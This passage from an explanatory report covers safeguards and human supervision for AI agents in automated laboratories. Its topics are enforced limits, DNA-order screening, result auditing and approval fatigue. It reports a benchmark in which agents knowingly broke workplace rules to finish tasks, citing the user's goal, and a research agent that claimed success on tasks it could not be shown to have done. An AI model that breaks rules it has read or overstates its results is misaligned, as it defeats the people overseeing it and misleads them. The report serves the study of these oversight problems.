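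The agent made 465 tool calls in the main record of the campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. Only one was blocked for lack of permission, when the agent tried to use the instrument before the researcher had switched on its permission to do so. The other 11 were repeated requests, duplicates and conflicts over a busy instrument. All 12 came in the first 52 minutes of the campaign. The longest stretch without a message from a researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, and the software refused or deferred no calls for at least the last seven and a half hours of it. Nobody tested the emergency stop.

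The campaign's limits could also be changed outside the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving them, the researcher decided to have every sample measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record. It did no harm, and a person had asked for it, but anyone relying on such a limit needs to know who or what can change it.

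### Enforced limits and written instructions

Suppose a pump must never exceed 5 millilitres a minute. If the limit is only in the agent's prompt, the model weighs it against the rest of its input, including the goal, and may misread it or make an exception. Pump control software with the limit built in rejects a request for 8 every time, regardless of the model's reasoning.

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on experience with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago. They recommend treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller" and putting limits as close to the hardware as possible. They suggest, for example, a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway would be read-only by default and would let the agent change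 only the settings on a short list. Rewriting the agent's code would not lift the restriction, because the gateway is a separate program. In *PUDA* (2026), a system for connecting agents to laboratory hardware, the agent similarly picks named commands and their settings, and driver code that people have reviewed moves the equipment.

The difference matters most when nobody is watching, because the agent must then settle any conflict between its goal and a rule by itself. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces where a user hands over a task and leaves. In 97 scenarios, the agent could finish the task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacked a second signature. The right response was to do what was allowed, stop and report. In half the runs, the researchers also told the agent to keep going until the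 work was done, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

| Where the agent found the rule | Broke it, no pressure to finish | Broke it, under pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually read the rules they broke. When they were under pressure to finish, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 89% of a sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. The agents most often cited the user's goal as their justification.

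This is a warning for laboratories, which often keep their safety rules in manuals and want unattended agents to keep working. In the benchmark, the software accepted the forbidden commands. A payment program that required both signatures would have prevented that violation regardless of the agent's reasoning. *LabGuard* (2026) applies this idea to laboratory robots, turning written rules into automatic checks of things like the order of steps, heat and pouring speed. Its results varied a lot on long or safety-sensitive tasks, partly because the robots had learned each task from only about 50 demonstrations.

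The percentages don't predict how often an agent would break a laboratory's rules, because the tasks were office work and every one forced a choice between the goal and a rule. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7%. A laboratory could therefore reduce the risk through its choice of model, but it would have to test models on the kind of work the laboratory does. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 33 models and found that good scores on general multiple-choice safety questions were a poor guide to safe behaviour in laboratory settings.

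*SOCpilot* (2026) measures the effect of an enforced check in work on computer-security incidents. Models from different providers received the same written policy and broke it at different rates. Once a separate program checked their proposals against the policy, the rates fell almost to zero. All the violations involved two rules about getting approval, so the check's other rules remain untested.

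Enforced limits cover only what somebody thought to write down, which is how the wrong measurement type got past the fixed rules on La Agente Óptima's flow-chemistry robot. The accelerator at the Advanced Photon Source also uses Osprey, which checks every change an agent requests against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each. But Osprey does not yet settle conflicts between two agents working on the same part of the machine. Du and colleagues say this has caused no practical difficulty so far, since most of the agents' work there only reads data. This gap will need fixing before agents get wider control, because every experiment at the facility depends on that one accelerator. Le Houx wants a person in charge of shared equipment of this kind.

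Late in 2026, the main safeguards against accidents stood as follows:

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Separate software that enforces limits on an agent's commands | In use in Toronto and at the Advanced Photon Source; the Toronto refusals were nearly all routine conflicts |
| Human approval of a whole plan | In use at the Advanced Light Source, with one live measurement described in detail |
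| Emergency stop for an agent | Built in Toronto but not tested in the campaign |
| Slowing down near a limit, and simulating each operation first | Proposed for laboratories in *Safe-SDL*, which has no deployment results of its own |
| Automatic return to closer supervision after an incident | Proposed in *Safe-SDL* |
| More freedom after a clean record | Proposed in *Safe-SDL* |

### Deliberate misuse

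A run can stay within every limit on temperature, pressure and movement and still serve a harmful purpose. Aspuru-Guzik and co-workers acknowledge that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a chemical-safety assessment before anyone approves a campaign. To prevent misuse, somebody also has to judge who is running the experiment and why.

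The laboratory first decides who may use its system. In Toronto, users must log in and can access only the campaigns and records they have permission for. The software attributes actions to an account, so a person is accountable for what the agent did. *Safe-SDL* describes how laboratories that accept experiments over the internet can also check incoming commands against the experiments they have authorized.

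Developers train language models to refuse some requests. A refusal comes before any planning or purchase, but the model often has little more than the wording of the request to go on, so it may turn away a legitimate safety researcher or help someone whose purpose isn't apparent. *Safe-SDL* therefore treats refusals as fallible and adds a list of permitted materials, enforced by software separate from the model. ChemCrow, the chemistry agent from 2023, screens requests against lists of controlled chemicals before it plans anything. A laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own computers takes on much of the responsibility for such checks.

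An institution usually has more information than a model about who is making a request and why. Zhang and colleagues write that institutional approval and on-site training remain necessary even with their safety software, and that physical work must follow the institution's rules on chemicals and biological safety. *Safe-SDL* would make lead scientists responsible for the purpose and ethics of the research, safety engineers and compliance officers for the limits, and equipment makers for hardware that stays within them. This division is sensible, but institutions often review a project before it starts, and an agent may change direction many times afterward. Approval would offer more protection if it covered a defined range of experiments and lapsed when the agent proposed an experiment outside it.

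Suppliers can provide a check from outside the laboratory. The clearest example is the screening of orders for synthetic nucleic acids (custom-made DNA and RNA). ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness agency, describes the aim as keeping people without a legitimate and peaceful purpose from obtaining material that could be misused. Suppliers began screening voluntarily. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that a group of them formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen both orders and customers, keep records and flag potentially problematic orders to the authorities.

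The US government added its own framework in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes it as a condition of federal funding for life-science research that restricts which suppliers funded researchers may buy from. The framework covers both nucleic acids and the benchtop machines that make them. Suppliers and manufacturers must screen orders and assess whether each customer is legitimate, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

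An executive order of 5 May 2025 then required federal agencies to revise or replace the framework. In September 2026, ASPR still listed the new version as forthcoming, so laboratories and suppliers had a 2024 text that they knew would change. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, called for Congress to support screening requirements beyond federally funded work. In June 2026, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record keeping, as reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

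Suppliers can screen orders the same way whether a person or an agent designed them, which is a clear advantage for automated research. But this framework covers only DNA and RNA. For searches like those described earlier for alloys, catalysts and reaction conditions, preventing misuse depends more on access rules and institutional review.

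## Can people check the results, and how closely should they supervise?

People can check some results well, but developers often don't publish the records needed to do so, and agents can produce results faster than anyone can read them. How closely people should supervise an agent depends mainly on what it is about to do. Even King, who argues for greater autonomy, would require a person to authorize hazardous or irreversible actions.

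### What outsiders can check

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, audited systems that automate research. They searched collections of preprints and conference papers, mostly for work from 2023 to June 2026, and screened 125 records. Of the 35 works they kept, they read 26 in full. Two of those were studies or position papers, which left 24 systems that somebody could run. For each one they recorded what the developers had released and where people took part:

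| What the developers disclosed | Systems, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one point at which people take part | 21 | 88% |
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How they selected the reported results | 16 | 67% |
| Random seeds or records of runs | 9 | 38% |
| A method for checking whether results are new | 9 | 38% |

Readers need the record of a run as well as the code to check what an agent did, because the code shows only what the system can do. Agents vary from run to run, so a reader with only the code can't tell whether the published result was typical or the best of fifty attempts. Ding and colleagues also didn't test whether the released code still works. They cite Angermeir and co-workers, who tried to replicate 18 published studies that used language models. Some of the studies had code that ran, but the team could not fully reproduce any of them.

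The 88% figure is weak evidence of how closely people supervise these systems, because a person who only supplies a topic counts as taking part, just like one who approves every step. The figure for novelty checks should also be read with care, because a system can have a check that doesn't work, as the A-Lab did. Ding and colleagues found no system whose developers had independently validated their novelty check.

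Nine of the 24 systems ran closed loops. In seven, results influenced the next step only through an internal measure, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer's verdict. Ding and colleagues call these loops mechanical. The developers of an eighth system claimed a closed loop but released nothing that shows how the feedback works. Only CAMEO had an outside check in the loop, because physical measurements of a material decided which experiment came next. CAMEO dates from 2020 and doesn't use a language model.

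Under this count's strict rule, a physical experiment must guide what a system tries next. ChatBattery's final candidate was made in a laboratory, but the system didn't count because that test came at the end and did not guide the search. MASTER, which looked for metals that bind carbon monoxide, counted as mechanical because no physical experiment guided its search. That classification is debatable because Ding and colleagues elsewhere put simulators in the same class as physical measurements, and a quantum-mechanical calculation is quite different from a language model's assessment of its own work.

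The audit also covers mostly computational research. Nineteen of its 24 systems do research on AI and machine learning, where outsiders can inspect the code and data. Its finding that no language-model system had an outside check in its loop therefore doesn't extend to laboratory science. Óptima and the catalyst agent in Liverpool both used physical measurements to decide what to test next. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that, over several rounds of laboratory tests, designed single strands of DNA to bind to chosen targets. When tests against several targets showed that the strands bound too indiscriminately, the agents traced the problem to certain patterns in the sequencing data and switched to other families of structures.

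One person did the main classification, and a second independently classified ten of the systems. They agreed on 90% of the entries for released material, 60% for novelty checks, 60% for the selection of results and 50% for the level of autonomy. The second person read only the abstracts, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information. The 90% is a little puzzling, since Ding and colleagues say that abstracts rarely mention released code. The gap between the 20 systems with code and the nine with seeds or run records is large enough that a few classification errors would not close it. The figures for novelty checks and the selection of results are less secure, and Ding and colleagues treat them as showing a direction rather than an exact rate.

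### How strong is each kind of check?

A result can come with complete records and still rest on a weak check. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by whether passing shows that a claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right:

| Rank | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof | The program Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof |
| 2 | Executable test | A coding agent's program gives the right output on test cases |
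| 3 | Physical measurement or simulation | A self-driving laboratory measures how well a film conducts electricity |
| 4 | Comparison with sources | A reader confirms that a cited paper supports a statement in a literature review |
| 5 | A stand-in score or a trained checker | A system keeps any change that raises its benchmark score |
| 6 | Expert judgement | A chemist decides whether a proposed mechanism is plausible |
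| 7 | Agreement between agents | Several agents vote for the same answer |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | A language model rates a paper it has just written |

Even a formal proof establishes only the formal statement, and someone has to confirm that it matches what the mathematician meant. A physical measurement establishes less, since it can show that a film conducts well but not why. An agent can therefore run a sound experiment, get a real result and attach an invented explanation.

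One system may therefore deserve several ranks. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that decides where to point a telescope. Later observations show whether it chose the right place, but nothing checks what it concludes from the light it collects. They warn that a strong check on one claim can lend credibility to an unchecked one. The A-Lab dispute was partly like this, because the X-ray patterns were real measurements and the argument was about what they meant.

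The ranking seems to put experts too low for laboratory science. Ding and colleagues place them sixth because a system can mislead a person more easily than a test program. But chemists found known compounds among the A-Lab's results that its software had failed to recognize, and a conclusion can pass a comparison with its sources even when it doesn't follow from them. The ranking better reflects how easily a system can get around a check than how many mistakes the check will catch.

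Ranking a model's own opinion low is easier to defend. In one audit that Ding and colleagues cite, a research agent that relied on prompts alone claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but the audit could not verify any of those claims.

### More results than anyone can read

Agents have made ideas easier to produce without making most tests much faster, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. A computer can verify a formal proof, but cells take time to grow no matter how many robots a laboratory has. Even in mathematics, Thang Luong, who led one of the company's proof-writing projects, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

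One of the essay's examples shows why reading cannot replace testing. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two from his own reading and experience, and Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs showed any benefit, while two of the agent's blocked fibrosis. Five drugs are far too few to show that the agent chooses better than an expert, and companies tend to report their successes. But even with decades of experience, Peltz did not predict the test results. A laboratory can easily test five drugs, but not every plausible drug an agent might suggest.

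Google DeepMind wants governments to fund more experimental facilities, open existing ones to outside researchers and invest in automated laboratories. The company develops agents, so it would benefit from public money spent on testing the ideas they produce. But the shortage of testing capacity is real, and *Aptamers as a sandbox* also describes laboratory testing as the main bottleneck in biological discovery. Google DeepMind also suggests letting peer reviewers use agents, starting with fairly objective work such as detecting errors. That would save reading time, but it is one of the weaker kinds of check and would not add more testing.

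Written results can also accumulate faster than people can check them. The company Analemma's Fully Automated Research System (FARS) produced more than 166 research papers in 417 hours (about 17 days), or about one every two and a half hours. A reviewer who spent four hours on each paper and worked 40 hours a week would need almost 17 weeks to read them all.

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents charts for supervising collections of AI-written papers, and tries them on the first 103 FARS papers. The charts show how review scores vary, which criticisms often occur together, how topics and weaknesses change over time, and which fields have better papers. Low-scoring papers more often made weak comparisons with existing methods, omitted related work, and did too little statistical testing. A supervisor who sees the same fault in many papers can fix the system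 that writes them instead of correcting each paper.

The chart used to pick out papers for people to read is less convincing. It plots novelty against impact. Novelty is the rarity of a paper's keywords among the 103 papers, so a well-studied subject looks novel if FARS seldom writes about it. Impact is a score from an automated reviewer, and 75.7% of the scores fall between 5.0 and 6.0, so they don't separate the papers much. The chart divides the papers at the median of each measure, so some will almost always land in the promising quadrant, even if the whole collection is poor.

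AI wrote and reviewed the papers, and another language model extracted the criticisms from the reviews. People then verified and standardized the categories. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors from the papers and the reviews may compound. They have not yet formally tested the charts with subject experts, so nobody knows whether the charts help people find good or bad papers.

Another approach is to save experts' attention by giving them less to review. *AIMBio-Mat* (2026), a design for a materials and biomedical research platform, has the AI propose a short list of experiments. An expert can accept a proposal, override it or ask for more evidence, and the platform logs each decision. However, the expert may never learn about a good candidate that didn't make the list.

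She could also check a random sample. Suppose a run produces 1,000 results and 50 are wrong. If she checks 60 at random, she has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error, but on average she will find only three of the 50. Sampling is therefore a good way to decide whether to trust a batch, but it leaves most of the errors uncorrected.

### How much supervision is right?

Mohammad Hosseini, who teaches preventive medicine at Northwestern University, doubts that science needs autonomous AI. In an opinion piece in Newsday, he argues that claims of lower costs often leave out the people who oversee the system and verify its work. He also objects that autonomous tools produce a lot of low-quality output for people to sort through, and that opaque methods make it hard to explain to the public how a result came about. He would instead have AI check the work of human scientists.

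There is some evidence for both parts of his argument. Óptima's apparent cost saving left out the operator's time. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) describes a researcher who used an AI system to test algorithms from his own published papers. The system flagged an error, and after investigating, he agreed and asked the journal to retract the paper.

Hosseini's objections apply much more to some tasks than to others. Opaque reasoning matters less when an AI proposes a catalyst, which a laboratory can test, than when it proposes an explanation. An autonomous tool can also be useful even if science could manage without it. In its better run, the Liverpool agent came close to the chemists' result and spent far less time reasoning than they did.

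In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) would let AI do more but have scientists choose which experiments to pursue. AI would continuously review the hypotheses against new results and keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. They contrast biomedicine with mathematics, where a system can generate huge numbers of candidates because checking each one takes very little time or money. A biomedical test is slow and expensive and often settles only part of the question, so a badly chosen one wastes a lot of both.

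But people don't always choose better, as the liver drugs suggest, and waiting for their choices could hold up a fast laboratory. The Liverpool chemists thought for about 13 minutes about each experiment. That delay is negligible for a test that takes a month, but at the A-Lab's pace of 21 experiments a day it would add up to four and a half hours daily. The proposal therefore suits slow, expensive experiments best. It would also be unwise to leave the record entirely to a language model, given how often agents ignored evidence in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues. The model could only suggest links, and an ordinary database could store them.

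Ai2, a research institute that builds open-source AI, argues that scientists should be able to change an agent's instructions, data or tools during a long project without starting again. Its AutoDiscovery system produced statistically surprising hypotheses that made little biological or clinical sense until cancer researchers added their knowledge. Óptima's droplet search likewise improved most after its operator supplied the ethanol limit.

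However, an expert may steer an agent away from the unfamiliar ideas that made it worth using, and she has to keep following the work to steer it. Ai2 says that AutoDiscovery became much more useful with expert help but doesn't measure the improvement. A distinction made by Hoifung Poon, a speaker at Ai2's event, can help people decide where to focus their supervision. They can delegate tedious tasks such as searching records fairly freely because the output is easy to verify, but an unexpected mechanism needs further analysis and replication.

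King argues for more autonomy, and his best evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and co-workers. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were most common in decision-making tasks, while gains were more likely in tasks that involved creating content. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person often made the result worse. King concludes that requiring people to approve every action may slow science without making it more reliable. He would base the level of supervision on a system's past performance, how uncertain the situation is, and whether a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

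The main weakness of this argument is that average performance is a poor guide to rare, serious errors, and laboratories supervise in large part to prevent those. The person may also know something the agent cannot, as when the light shifted behind Óptima's droplets. Finally, a laboratory has to know whether the person or the agent is better at a task before it can leave the other out, and for a new kind of experiment it usually doesn't. King partly accepts this, since he would give a system more autonomy only after it had proved reliable with less.

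Some of the disagreement disappears if people decide how to supervise individual actions instead of whole systems. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes basing permission on each action and its setting. A system could run low-risk code by itself, with limits on computing and network access, but would need authorization to use scarce materials or a physical instrument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise accepts that people can't approve every step of a long run. It proposes that they decide at set points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive or reversible an action is, and that these requirements relax as an agent proves reliable.

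Matching supervision to the risk of each action is more sensible than using one level for an entire project, but it depends on recognizing in advance which actions are risky. Recording Óptima's failed droplet tests as 180° misled its search, but that choice looked like a minor, easily reversed programming detail, so a rule based on risk would probably have allowed it.

### When approval is more than a formality

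King writes that a person who approves an agent's work needs adequate information, time, authority and competence. Without them, he warns, the approver creates only an illusion of accountability.

Even conscientious reviewers can become less effective over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Those who rarely do the underlying work lose the skill to notice when something is wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to intervene when necessary.

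Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from programming, writing and older kinds of automation, and some of it is self-reported, so the size of the effect in laboratories is uncertain. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that judging the pages a search engine returns is different from deciding whether to grant an agent permission in the middle of a plan that the person has to keep in mind. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

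As Ding and colleagues point out, a record of approvals looks the same whether the reviewer studied each item or approved it without reading it. If she approves 99 plans out of 100, the plans may be excellent or she may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many she catches. In a laboratory, separate software would have to stop any plan with a planted error from reaching the equipment if she missed it.

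Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them. Grouping related steps into one review would reduce interruptions, while breaks and rotation would limit fatigue. An organization could track whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. Their list draws on research in several fields and includes some new ideas, but they did not test the measures together on people supervising agents.

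Supervisors also need expertise, which takes longer to provide than breaks. King worries that researchers who have never analysed raw data may not recognize a misleading automated analysis, and that the routine work laboratories most want to automate is how junior scientists learn. Google DeepMind suggests that training may need periods without agents. Mitchell and colleagues propose that experienced staff also practise regularly without AI.

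The reviewer also needs to see the right part of the work. *Discovery Foundation Models* recommends showing her the exact action, the expected outcomes and their uncertainty, the alternatives, the risks and the conditions for stopping, instead of a polished summary. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave feedback to a coding agent but could see only its programs' output. The agent never completed the full task, because many different bugs could produce the same faulty output. Once people could see the code, the process worked again.

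But more detail doesn't always help. Ding and colleagues report that leading models correctly identified the step where a group of agents had gone wrong only about 14% of the time. A complete log is essential for an investigation, but someone with ten minutes to approve a plan needs the few facts that could change her decision, and access to the log if she has doubts.

The reviewer must also be free to refuse approval. Mitchell and colleagues would bar anyone who benefits from an agent's output from approving it, and would drop productivity targets that reward quick approval. For example, a student whose thesis depends on a run finishing by Friday is a poor choice as its only reviewer. King wants institutions to decide, before a system starts, who may authorize each class of experiment, who can suspend the run, and who verifies the conclusions. Whoever can suspend the run also needs a tested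 emergency stop.
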